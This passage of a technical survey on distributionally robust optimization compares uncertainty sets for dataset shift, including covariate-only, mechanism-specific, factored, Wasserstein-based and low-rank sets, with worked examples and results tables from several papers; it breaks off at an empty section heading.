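The worst case over subpopulations defined by X and C together then exceeds the covariate-only worst case by at most δ. The training method has a matching parameter, which gives the covariate-only method at zero and the joint method as it grows without limit. In simulations with a hidden variable, settings that allowed for more confounding did better as the hidden variable's true influence grew. However, we can't determine the right δ from the data, because C is unobserved.

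### The price of estimating the expected loss

The joint worst case can be estimated from the losses alone, whereas estimating the covariate-only worst case also requires estimating R(x). If n inputs each come with m independent labels, simple averages estimate the worst case with an error of order 1/√n or 1/√m, whichever is larger. Usually each input occurs only once, so the only direct estimate of R(x) is the single observed loss, and using it reduces to the joint method.

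Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that R changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Training can transfer some of a point's loss to other points, with a penalty that increases with distance. This mostly averages away an isolated high loss among low ones but preserves clusters of high losses. With L = 0 the method reduces to ERM, and as L grows it approaches the joint method.

The method minimises an upper bound on the worst case, indexed by a number p between 1 and 2. With d inputs, the trained model's worst-case risk exceeds the best value of this bound by an amount that shrinks at the rate

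n^(−(p − 1)/(d + 1)).

With p = 2 and ten inputs, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data. With 50 inputs, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much. A smaller p brings the bound closer to the true worst case but slows convergence further. With p = 1.5 and ten inputs, the factor is about 4 million. For the joint chi-square ball, the factor is about four at the rate Duchi and Namkoong proved, regardless of the number of inputs.

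Specifying which variables can shift removes the influence of all the others on the worst case, but makes that worst case harder to estimate in high dimensions. Letting fewer inputs shift doesn't improve the guaranteed convergence rate. The proof relies on the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the joint distribution of inputs and label, so the d + 1 in the exponent counts every variable, including those that can't shift.

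The slow rate applies only to overestimates. If L is known, the estimate falls below the quantity it bounds by at most order n^(−1/4), in any dimension. It can exceed that quantity by much more, so a small sample makes the method too cautious but rarely too optimistic. In simulations with up to 50 inputs, the method beat both ERM and the joint method on the worst 5% of inputs once the sample exceeded 1,000. Those simulations are easier than the worst case the theorem covers, because only one input affects the label.

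Evaluating a finished model is easier than training one. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) first estimates the expected loss given chosen covariates, then averages the upper tail of that expected loss. The estimates converged to the true value in a simulation with a single normal covariate and sample sizes from 1,000 to 256,000.

### Word pairs, wine and reoffending

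The cleanest real-data test by Duchi and colleagues uses word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Averaging the ratings removes most of the label noise. ERM made large errors on about 5% of the test pairs, where its predictions were close to random. The joint method cut the error on these pairs by nearly half, and the covariate-only method cut it further.

For wine quality, they trained linear models on 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines. With α = 0.15, the covariate-only method had a lower loss than ERM and the joint method, on white wines overall and on the worst subgroups of every size tested. The advantage held as they varied the smoothness setting from 0.1 to 300. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, and their chemistry probably relates to quality differently, so the method's guarantees don't cover this shift. The result is evidence that the method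 can help even when its assumptions don't hold, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty set contained the target distribution.

The third test uses COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Zhai and colleagues found that both joint methods did worse than ERM on it. Duchi and colleagues set α = 0.4, trained linear classifiers, and split the test data by one attribute at a time. The table shows ERM's error in the worse half of each split, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data, and how much that error changes, in percentage points, under the other methods. The chi-square ball has radius 1/α² − 1 = 5.25.

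| Attribute | ERM error | Joint CVaR | Joint chi-square | Covariate-only (L = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | +9.6 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.8 |

The covariate-only method avoids the damage that the joint methods do, which is what one would expect if label noise caused it. Its gain over ERM is small. The margins of error are 0.7 to 1.1 points, and the group with the highest error, in the split by youth, gained nothing. (Duchi and colleagues describe the largest improvement as 3% on the age split, but their own figures put it at 2.6 points for "other race".)

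### When one mechanism changes

Covariate shift is the wrong assumption when a change in practice alters what an input means. Suppose a hospital starts ordering a blood test for everyone instead of only for patients who look ill. Having a test result is then weaker evidence of illness, so the distribution of Y given X changes even though the patients and the disease are the same.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, handle such cases by dividing the variables, including the label, into Z, W and V. The distribution of Z stays fixed, W may change given Z, and V follows from both as before:

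P = P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z).

Only the middle factor, the mechanism that produces W, can shift. In the blood test example, W is the decision to order the test, and Z contains the patient's demographics and disease status.

The adversary again selects a share α of the data, but it must select the same share at every value of Z. With R(w, z) for the expected loss given W and Z, the worst case is

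E_P[ η(Z) + (1/α) · (R(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ ],

where η(z) is the value that R exceeds with probability α when Z = z. This is a separate CVaR for each value of Z, averaged over the unchanged distribution of Z. If the adversary could also choose among values of Z, a single threshold η would replace the function η(z), and the worst case would be at least as high.

Estimating it requires two unknown functions, R and η. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit both with machine learning on one part of the data and evaluate them on another. They then add a correction based on the difference between the actual losses and the fitted R. With the correction, the final error shrinks like 1/√N even if the two fitted functions converge more slowly, as long as their largest errors shrink faster than N^(−1/3). This is a much better rate than the one for training, but a flexible model may not reach N^(−1/3) when W and Z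 contain many continuous variables. The variance also grows like 1/α², so small subpopulations need a lot of data.

Their experiment is a rare check of a worst-case estimate against a real second hospital. They trained a random forest to diagnose sepsis on records from one hospital's emergency department (278,947 visits in total) and evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. That hospital ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, while a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In the worst-case analysis, the ordering rate reached 23% at α = 0.39. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate for that α and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

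The bound was therefore hardly conservative in this case. But the researchers chose α using the second hospital's ordering rate, and one pair of hospitals isn't enough to tell how often the agreement would recur. They also found that even doubling the ordering rate reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

### Why the worst 20% can still be implausible

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show with a small simulated example that isolating the right mechanism may not be enough. Half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Test results are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy. The model predicts "healthy" for anyone without a test and "sick" for anyone with a result above −1. It correctly classifies 93% of tested sick patients, 31%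 of tested healthy patients, all untested healthy patients and no untested sick patients, so its accuracy is 75%.

Now suppose only the testing decision can change, given disease status, and the adversary picks the worst 20% conditional subpopulation. In the original data, 27% of healthy patients were tested and 27% of sick patients were not, so the adversary can choose 20% of the healthy who were all tested and 20% of the sick who were all untested. In the resulting population, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick patient, and the model's accuracy is 16%.

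The same thing happens for every α up to 0.27. Even at α = 0.5, the adversary can raise testing to 54% among the healthy and lower it to 46% among the sick, which cuts accuracy to 53%. No hospital would test healthy people more often than sick ones. The limit on subpopulation size restricts how far the testing rates move but not in which direction, so the adversary can still choose the direction that hurts the model most, as it does with the joint ball, even though only one mechanism can change.

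### Shifts with a few parameters

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change itself with a few parameters. They assume that the shifting mechanism belongs to an exponential family:

P(w | z) = g(w) · exp( η(z)ᵀT(w) − A(η(z)) ),

where T(w) is a list of statistics of w, η(z) is now the family's natural parameter and A makes the probabilities add to 1. For a yes-or-no variable this is no restriction at all, because T(w) = w and η(z) is simply the log-odds. A shift replaces η(z) by η(z) + s(z; δ), where the modeller chooses the function s and δ measures the size of the change. The density ratio is

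r_δ = exp( s(z; δ)ᵀT(w) + A(η(z)) − A(η(z) + s(z; δ)) ).

If several mechanisms change, their ratios multiply. The product depends only on the variables whose mechanisms change and the variables that influence them, so it stays the same whether the rest of the data point is one number or a large image.

In the testing example, let s = δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₀ + δ₁ for sick ones, so that δ₀ changes testing for everyone and δ₁ changes it only for the sick. Thams and colleagues imagine showing the worst case to medical experts, who rule out what is unrealistic, and then repeating the analysis. With no limits, worst-case accuracy is the 16% found above. Limiting δ₁ to between −1 and 1 raises it to 50%, but the worst case is then a hospital that tests nobody. Setting δ₁ to zero and letting the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 percentage points raises it to 69%.

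The table compares these results with the other uncertainty sets. The joint and covariate-only values follow from the same simulated model.

| What can change | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Everything, worst 20% | 0% |
| Inputs only (test ordered, test result), worst 20% | 62% |
| Testing given disease status, worst 20% | 16% |
| Testing, with a limit on δ₁ only | 50% |
| Testing, same log-odds change for all, at most 20 points fewer tests | 69% |

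The covariate-only value of 62% is not a valid bound for a change in testing policy, because it assumes that 27% of untested patients will always be sick. If the hospital stops testing, 50% of untested patients will be sick, and accuracy will fall to 50%. Similarly, the 69% is valid only if testing changes in the way the experts consider plausible. Discarding bad cases until the answer looks reasonable can produce false confidence, and Thams and colleagues warn that a set that omits important real changes gives misleading results.

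### Finding the worst parameters

Searching for the worst δ is generally hard when there are several parameters, because the expected loss can have many local peaks. Reweighting the data for each candidate δ is also noisy. For a shift in the mean of a normal variable, the variance of the reweighted estimate grows like exp(δ²).

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0. Take the simplest shift, s = δ. The slope of the density ratio at zero is T(W) − E_P[T(W) | Z]. Since the shifted loss is E_P[r_δ ℓ], its own slope is the average covariance between the loss and T(W) given Z. Adding the second-order term gives

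E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + δᵀa + ½ δᵀBδ,

a = E_P[cov(ℓ, T | Z)],

B = E_P[cov(ℓ, (T − E_P[T | Z])(T − E_P[T | Z])ᵀ | Z)].

Both a and B are averages over the training distribution, so the method needs no reweighting. Standard algorithms can efficiently find the maximum over all δ of length at most λ, even though the function is not concave. For small λ, the worst case is roughly the mean loss plus λ times the length of a. This slope, the length of a, measures how strongly the loss depends on the shifting mechanisms, whereas the slope for a joint chi-square ball is the standard deviation of the whole loss.

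The approximation error is at most ½‖δ‖² times the largest change in the relevant covariance between no shift and the full shift. The approximation is exact for linear models with squared loss when the mean of normal variables shifts.

The image experiment used faces from a generator trained on CelebA, so that the researchers could change the attributes and produce new images to check the predictions. A classifier predicted gender. The distributions of eight other attributes, such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, could shift, and were described by 31 log-odds parameters in total. The table gives averages over 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each. The classifier's accuracy without a shift was 91.2%.

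| Limit λ on the shift | True accuracy under the shift found | Predicted by the approximation | Predicted by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

The approximation can still find harmful shifts when it no longer predicts their effect well, and reweighting then gives the better prediction. Reweighting worked badly when it was also used for the search. At λ = 2, it predicted 82.1% accuracy for shifts under which the true accuracy was 88.9%, because the search tended to select parameters whose estimates happened to be too low. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations.

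A typical shift at λ = 2 raised the share of bald people among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lowered it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4% and among older men from 62.2% to 45.5%. It also changed the other attributes, and the classifier's error rose from 8.8% to 12.6%. The KL terms of all the changed attributes add up to a divergence of about 0.09. A joint KL ball of that radius has a worst-case error of about 23%, so it overstates the rise in error nearly fourfold.

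The experiment favours the structured set in two ways. The generator guarantees that images with given attributes keep the same distribution, whereas a new camera or country might change it, and the researchers observed every attribute that shifted. The set can also become conservative again as the number of mechanisms grows, just as the earlier sets did as the number of variables grew. A limit of λ = 2 allows one log-odds to move by 2, or all 31 to move by 0.36 each. To cover a change of size δ in each of m parameters, λ must be δ√m, which also allows the adversary to change the most harmful parameter alone by δ√m.

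### Separate budgets for two sources of shift

Often both the inputs and the outcomes may change, but by different amounts. Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022) study this in *Factored DRO* for contextual bandits, in which a policy sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. For example, a campaign might decide which letter to send to each voter. The contexts may shift because the population changes, and the rewards because the letters become more or less effective.

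The joint ball limits the total divergence but not how it is split between contexts and rewards. Factored DRO sets a separate KL radius for each, so the calculation has two steps. The KL dual first gives the worst expected reward for every context and action. Applying the dual again to those values gives the worst distribution of contexts.

Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time in one context and 40% in another, and both are equally common. A context budget of 0.1 allows the harder context to grow to 72% of cases, which can lower the success rate from 60% to 51%. Adding a reward budget of 0.001 lowers the worst case to 49%. A joint ball with the combined budget of 0.101 lowers it to 38%. In that worst case, the harder context grows to only 59% of cases, and about five sixths of the budget goes to making failures more common within each context.

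With yes-or-no rewards, Hu and colleagues' theorem about the 0–1 loss suggests that the joint ball will favour the same policy as ordinary training. Mu and colleagues observed this in their experiments. Using data from a study of letters meant to raise voter turnout, they trained policies in one city and tested them in others, chosen because their populations were very different. Factored DRO did better than the joint ball and two non-factored baselines. It also did best in a simulation and on an image task, but it did worse than ordinary training when the test population was nearly the same as the training population. With continuous rewards the joint ball also learned good policies, so its failure is largely specific to yes-or-no rewards.

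The user must now choose two radii instead of one. The guarantee also depends on the probability of the rarest combination of context and action. The error shrinks like √(log n / n), but only once n exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to the square of that probability. With 20 yes-or-no context variables and two actions, the threshold is above 100 trillion. For large context spaces, Mu and colleagues use regression to estimate the rewards, but this approach does not have the same guarantee.

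*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) reverses the covariate shift assumption by keeping the distribution of contexts fixed and putting a KL ball around the distribution of rewards given each context. This is the right set if only the outcomes change, but it brings back the sensitivity to label noise. For a classifier that errs on 10% of cases at every input, a conditional ball of radius 0.19 gives a worst-case error of 33%, the same as the joint ball.

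### How caution responds to a larger shift

With an unstructured set, allowing a larger shift makes the decision more cautious, but with a structured set it can make the decision less cautious. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) show this in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* with a one-variable linear programme. The decision x lies between −1 and 1 and costs c · x, where the unit cost c is unknown. The decision maker observes z, and c = z + ε, where z and ε are independent normal variables with mean zero. The aim is to minimise the α-quantile of the cost given z, where α is now a confidence level above 0.5. The best choice is −1 if c is positive with enough confidence, 1 if it is negative with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. Choosing 0 is the conservative solution, since its cost is always zero.

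At deployment, the mean of z rises by s, but the distribution of c given z stays the same. With both standard deviations equal to 1 and α = 0.8, someone who knows this chooses 0 only when z is between −0.84 and 0.84, which happens less often as s grows.

The alternative is a ball containing every normal distribution of (c, z) with the same covariance and a mean shift of length at most √2 · s, the smallest length that covers the target. The ball includes shifts that move c and z in opposite directions and change the mean of c given z by up to 2s. The decision maker must then choose 0 whenever z is within 0.84 + 2s of zero.

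| Shift s | Chance of choosing 0, structured | Chance of choosing 0, ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | over 99% |

(The formula that Cai and colleagues print has √2 · s in place of 2s. This makes the ball somewhat less cautious, with 90% at s = 1, but its caution still grows with the shift.)

This ball limits the length of the mean shift, not a divergence, so the figures in the table do not carry over directly to a KL ball. Cai and colleagues also assume that the structured method is given the exact density ratio, but it doesn't need the ratio in this example. The distribution of c given z is the same before and after the shift, so assuming covariate shift is enough to determine the decision.

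Their general method does need the ratio, which it estimates from unlabelled target inputs and uses to set the width of a range that should contain the cost 80% of the time. In a simulation in which every input's mean rose by one standard deviation, a range that ignored the shift contained the cost 78% of the time with two inputs, 55% with four and 42% with eight. With a neural-network estimate of the ratio, trained with 4,000 unlabelled target points, the figures were 78%, 81% and 83%.

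## Can the geometry of the inputs make the uncertainty set tighter?

We can restrict a shift to certain groups, variables or mechanisms only if we can name them. With images or sensor readings there may be nothing suitable to name, but people can often say which inputs are alike, which directions of change are plausible, or which features a decision depends on. Several methods build this information into the uncertainty set. Most replace the f-divergence with a transport cost for moving data points, so their guarantees do not carry over to divergence balls.

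### What an f-divergence leaves out

An f-divergence depends on how much more or less probable each point becomes, but not on where the points lie. Suppose a training sample consists of three temperature readings of 20.0, 20.1 and 35.0 degrees. Moving some weight from the first reading to the second gives the same divergence as moving that weight from the first to the third. Under KL or chi-square, putting any weight on a reading outside the sample makes the divergence infinite, whether that reading is 20.05 or 500.

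*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between changing the likelihood of outcomes and changing the outcomes themselves. Its general definition of divergence allows Q to put probability where P has none. The penalty per unit of such probability is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows, which is infinite for KL and chi-square but finite for total variation and squared Hellinger distance. Even a finite penalty does not depend on the distance between outcomes, so it is the same for 20.05 as for 500. If a total variation ball lets 1% of the probability move, that 1% can go to the worst outcome in the whole space.

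### Paying for distance

The Wasserstein distance charges for movement. A transport plan π specifies how much probability goes from each point z to each point z′ in order to turn P into Q, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(Q, P) = ( min over π of E_π[distance(z, z′)^p] )^(1/p).

For p = 1, the Wasserstein distance W_p(Q, P) is the average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Raising every temperature by 0.05 degrees gives a distance of 0.05, whether or not the sample contains the new values. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(Q, P) ≤ ε.

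The worst case over a divergence ball ranks classifiers by their ordinary error, but here the ranking also depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose two classifiers each have 5% error, and the adversary can move the inputs but not the labels. Every correctly classified input lies at distance 1 from the first classifier's decision boundary and at distance 0.1 from the second's. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.05, the adversary can push 5% of the inputs across the first boundary or 50% across the second, so the worst-case errors are 10% and 55%.

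Some shifts that need a large KL radius need only a small Wasserstein radius. For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, raising one reading by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.14 with p = 2, the same as raising both, whereas the KL divergence was 200 times as large. Changes in group proportions can have a small KL divergence but a large Wasserstein distance. If two equal groups change to shares of 60:40, a tenth of the population has to move from one group to the other. When the second group is a copy of the first, shifted by 1 in each of 1,000 coordinates, the distance for p = 1 is 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.16, although the KL divergence is still 0.02. A Wasserstein ball of that radius also lets the adversary move every data point by 3.16.

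### How the Wasserstein radius depends on dimension

For the earlier shift of 0.1 in each of 1,000 independent normal coordinates, the Wasserstein ball is no better than the KL ball. The shift moves every point a distance of 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.16, so the ball needs that radius to include the shifted distribution. The adversary can then shift the first coordinate alone by 3.16. This raises the expected value of the loss ℓ = x₁ by 3.16, the same as over the KL ball, while the true shift raises it by 0.1.

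High dimension also makes the ball slow to shrink as data accumulate, even without any shift. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider a ball around N sample points that must contain the distribution the sample came from with a given probability. The known bounds on the necessary radius are of order

N^(−1/max{d, 2p}),

where d is the number of variables. In high dimensions this is N^(−1/d), so with ten variables it takes 1,024 times as much data to halve the radius.

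A better proof could not improve this rate. When N points represent a distribution that fills a region of d-dimensional space, each point represents about 1/N of the region's volume, and a piece of that volume is about N^(−1/d) across. Chaouach and colleagues cite a matching lower bound, which holds for every set of N points and every distribution whose support has an interior. A ball with a smaller radius cannot contain the true distribution.

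These rates describe sampling error. If the target distribution Q also differs from P, then by the triangle inequality a ball whose radius is the sampling radius plus W_p(Q, P) contains Q.

### Independent components

Chaouach and colleagues improve the rate for data that split into independent parts, such as the disturbances acting on separate robots. They build a small Wasserstein ball for each part and combine the balls in one of two ways. The Wasserstein hyperrectangle contains only distributions whose parts are independent, with each part's distribution in its own ball. The multi-transport hyperrectangle contains the distributions that a single transport plan for the whole data point can reach within a separate budget for each part. This second set is larger because it also includes distributions with some dependence between the parts, but it is convex, so it suits many more loss functions.

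Both sets contain the true distribution with the chosen confidence, and both shrink like N^(−1/d_max), where d_max is the dimension of the largest part. With ten robots, three variables per robot and 10,000 samples, N^(−1/3) is 0.046, while N^(−1/30), the rate for all 30 variables together, is 0.74, ignoring constants. The user has to know which parts are independent. The computation also grows quickly, because the set is centred on every combination of the observed parts instead of on the sample itself. With 50 samples, two parts give 2,500 combinations and ten parts give about 10¹⁷.

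In one simulation, two drones move independently over a plane and can recharge only in one region. The task is to place a charging station in that region to minimise the drones' expected squared distance from it when both are there. With 50 samples, optimising over the structured set placed the station within 0.3 of the best location in 60% of 30 runs, compared with 13% for a Wasserstein ball of similar size.

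Much of this gain probably comes from the set's centre rather than its shape. Each drone is in the region 10% of the time, so both are there 1% of the time, and a sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no such case. Pairing every observed position of one drone with every observed position of the other produces about 25 such cases on average. The researchers also fixed the budgets in advance, so the simulation does not test the faster rate.

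Separate budgets can also help with a real shift, although Chaouach and colleagues do not study one. If each of the 1,000 normal coordinates has its own budget of 0.1, the set covers the shift, and the worst-case rise in ℓ = x₁ is 0.1, the true value. A KL budget of 0.005 for each coordinate gives the same result, so this part of the idea applies to divergences too. The improvement disappears when the loss depends on every coordinate, with weights of mixed signs. If the weights are all ±1/√1,000, the adversary can move each coordinate in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, and the worst-case rise is again 3.16.

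### Distances that follow the data

A Wasserstein ball based on straight-line distance can move a data point to a place where no real data lie, such as halfway between two photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) avoid this by assuming that high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. They connect each training point to its k nearest neighbours and let probability move only along these connections. Their method, Geometric Wasserstein DRO, only reweights the training points, as an f-divergence ball does, but the distance it assigns to a reweighting depends on the route along which the weight moves.

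The adversary starts with equal weights and changes them gradually. For point i with weight p_i and loss ℓ_i, the rate of change is

dp_i/dt = Σ_j w_ij κ_ij (ℓ_i − ℓ_j) + β Σ_j w_ij κ_ij (log p_j − log p_i),

where the sums run over the neighbours j, w_ij is the strength of the connection, and κ_ij is the current weight at whichever point the flow leaves. The first term moves weight towards neighbours with higher losses, and the second evens the weights out. The user sets the number of time steps instead of a radius.

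This helps distinguish a neglected minority from mislabelled points, which Zhai and colleagues could not do by loss alone. Minority points tend to lie close together, so weight can build up across the whole cluster. A mislabelled point among correctly labelled ones can take weight directly only from its neighbours, and weight from further away has to pass through them.

In a simulated regression with 10,000 training points, a misleading input is positively related to the label for 95% of the data and negatively related for the other 5%. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the training data. For the last column, the researchers corrupted the labels of 20 points.

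| Method | Majority | Minority | Minority, with 20 corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.845 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.339 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| Chi-square ball | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| KL ball | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.879 |
| Geometric Wasserstein | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.537 |

Corrupting 0.2% of the labels eliminated the divergence balls' advantage over ERM on the minority, but raised the geometric method's error there only slightly. The geometric method did, however, have a higher error on the majority. On new data with a stronger negative relation, its error stayed between 0.48 and 0.51, while the KL ball's was between 0.68 and 0.73.

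The method also did best in a classification task with 300 inputs generated from ten underlying variables. When the misleading attribute was reversed at test time, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 64% for the chi-square ball, 34% for the KL ball and 15% for ERM.

The user has to supply a graph that separates the relevant groups. With k = 100 in the regression, the two groups began to merge on the graph, and the minority's error rose to 0.673, close to the error with the KL ball. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that with a fully connected graph and no limit on the distance, their method becomes DRO over a KL ball. This is because the weights in the flow equation stop changing when they are proportional to exp(ℓ/β), which makes them the worst-case weights for KL.

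The theory gives no rate for covering the true distribution or a shifted one. Its main bound is on computational error, and it shows that the error in finding the worst-case weights falls exponentially with the running time. In the regression, the researchers generated the test data from the same low-dimensional structure as the training data, so that experiment does not show what happens when the structure changes.

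### Costs based on a learned representation

A robust method can gain nothing over the standard one when its transport cost is the same in every direction. Xu, Wood and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry*, study principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. With the ordinary Euclidean cost, the robust problem ranks the candidate sets of directions exactly as standard PCA does. They therefore use the geometry of the ball, as well as its size, to get a different result.

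Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take the geometry from other datasets. They assume that a few combinations of the inputs, θ₁ᵀx to θ_mᵀx, carry most of the information about the label and stay relatively stable across populations. Moving an input from x to u then costs

‖x − u‖² + Σ_j λ_j (θ_jᵀ(x − u))².

A larger λ_j limits how much the adversary can change the j-th combination, and an infinite λ_j forbids any change. With a single θ of length 1 and λ = 99, the adversary can move the data only a tenth as far in that direction as it could with λ = 0. The θ's must come from outside the target sample. For example, they could be regression coefficients fitted to related datasets or principal components of a large unlabelled sample.

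For linear regression with coefficients β, worst-case training amounts to minimising

√(mean squared error) + √δ · φ(β),

where δ is the radius and the penalty φ is small if β is close to a combination of the θ's. The model therefore pays little for relying on the stable combinations and more for relying on anything else.

Wang and colleagues choose δ so that, with a given probability, some distribution in the ball has the true coefficients as its best fit. The ball need not contain the true distribution. The required distance √δ shrinks like 1/√n when the number of inputs is fixed, as it does for standard Wasserstein balls under the same criterion. The representation instead improves the shape of the resulting confidence region for the coefficients, making it narrower in the stable directions and wider in the others.

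The region's wider directions help if future populations differ along them. Wang and colleagues prove that when the coefficients of future populations vary only outside the span of the θ's, the chance that the region contains them rises steadily with λ. If the coefficients also vary slightly inside the span, full alignment still gives a higher chance than no alignment, provided the estimated θ's are close enough to the true ones. These results concern coverage of a model's coefficients, which is a weaker property than coverage of the target distribution.

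In simulations with 50 inputs, the method's mean squared error on future populations was 25.7% lower than that of standard Wasserstein DRO. The researchers generated those populations from the model their theory assumes. In a second test, the method predicted the levels of nine proteins in real cells from 400 gene-expression measurements, using 360 observations. For more than half of the proteins, the share of variance explained was at least 0.1 higher than with standard Wasserstein DRO. The test cells came from the same batches as the training cells, so this result shows that borrowing information across datasets helps, but not that the method protects against a new shift.

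### Distances aimed at the decision

If only certain functions of the data affect the decision, the uncertainty set can ignore everything else. For example, *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) lets the adversary corrupt a fraction of the data as well as move it, and its error bounds depend less on dimension when the loss depends only on a few features.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the set through the losses themselves. It contains every Q with a bounded second moment that satisfies

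E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] − E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] ≤ ε for every available decision θ,

where P is the training sample. The user needs to know the loss function, the available decisions and enough about the tails of the data to bound the sampling error for each single decision. The radius ε then shrinks like N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, in any dimension. The corresponding rate for a Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution is N^(−1/max{2, d}).

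The definition also limits how cautious the method can be, because no decision's worst-case risk exceeds its training average by more than ε. If the adversary could raise every decision's risk by the full ε, the method would make the same choice as ERM. It departs from ERM only when raising one decision's risk by ε would raise another's by more than ε, which the definition rules out.

Fang and colleagues set ε for sampling error. To cover a shift, ε must be at least the largest rise in loss that the shift causes for any available decision. For the 1,000-coordinate shift, if the earlier weighted sums are limited to ten inputs each, ε is 0.32. The worst-case rise for ℓ = x₁ is then also 0.32, which is three times the true rise but a tenth of what the KL and Wasserstein balls allow. This advantage disappears if the decisions can use all 1,000 inputs.

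### Low-rank perturbations

In *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026) ask how much worst-case risk remains when the adversary can move the data only in a few shared directions. Their inputs are matrices, such as electricity demand with a row for each region and a column for each time of day. They evaluate the worst-case risk of a fixed model and do not study training.

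The adversary changes an input X to X + Z, where

Z = U C Vᵀ.

If X has m₁ rows and m₂ columns, U is an m₁ × r matrix whose columns are patterns across the rows, and V is an m₂ × s matrix whose columns are patterns across the columns. Within each matrix, the patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Only the r × s core C, which may be random, can vary from one observation to the next. A heatwave that raises demand in certain regions and follows one daily profile needs just one pattern of each kind. Physics sometimes provides such patterns. For instance, images of a fixed matte, convex object under different distant lights lie close to a nine-dimensional linear space.

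Two alternative budgets limit the size of Z. The Wasserstein budget is E‖Z‖² ≤ ρ², where ‖Z‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The moment budget requires that

E[vec(Z) vec(Z)ᵀ] ⪯ B,

where vec(Z) lists the entries of Z in one column. It limits the mean square of every weighted sum of the entries, so B can express, for example, that neighbouring entries tend to move together. Neither budget is a divergence, and the adversary moves data points instead of reweighting them.

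Let R be the worst-case risk when Z can be any matrix within the budget, and R_S the worst-case risk when Z must have the form UCVᵀ. The excluded risk is

Δ_S = R − R_S.

Δ_S is never negative, because the unrestricted adversary can also choose any restricted perturbation. Zhu and colleagues call the restriction lossless when Δ_S is zero.

### Which directions preserve the worst case

Under the moment budget, suppose the loss depends on Z only through a few features, S₀ᵀ vec(Z), and let S = V ⊗ U be the matrix that turns the core C into vec(Z). The restriction is lossless if

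range(B S₀) ⊆ range(S),

which means that the permitted directions include the loss's feature directions after multiplication by B. If the loss is strongly convex in the features, this condition is also necessary.

An example with two entries shows why B matters. Let the loss be z₁², the square of the first entry, and let B have ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Under the full budget, z₁² can average 1. If the adversary can change only z₁, the average can reach only 0.19, so the restriction excludes 81% of the rise in risk, even though the second entry does not affect the loss. The budget limits the mean square of the difference between the entries to 0.2, and changing z₁ alone changes that difference by the same amount. The budget's other constraints lower the limit to 0.19. The direction that excludes none of the rise is B times (1, 0), or (1, 0.9), which moves both entries together.

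Under the Wasserstein budget, the condition concerns the worst-case movements themselves. Let Z_i* be the change that the unrestricted adversary makes to observation i. The restriction is lossless exactly when the chosen patterns can reproduce every one of these changes:

U Uᵀ Z_i* V Vᵀ = Z_i* for every i.

This result assumes that the curvature of the loss is at most L and that the penalty λ* on movement is greater than L/2. Both assumptions hold for smooth losses and small enough radii. Zhu and colleagues also show that when the condition fails, the excluded risk lies between (2λ* − L)ρ(ρ − a) and (2λ* + L)ρ(ρ − a), where a is the root-mean-square size of the part of the changes that the patterns can reproduce. A small lossless set may not exist, because the worst-case changes can point in every direction.

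A direction has to be kept if the loss is sensitive to it and the budget allows movement along it, even if the data vary little in that direction. This differs from the usual criterion for reducing dimension, which is to keep the directions where the data vary most.

### The precipitation experiment

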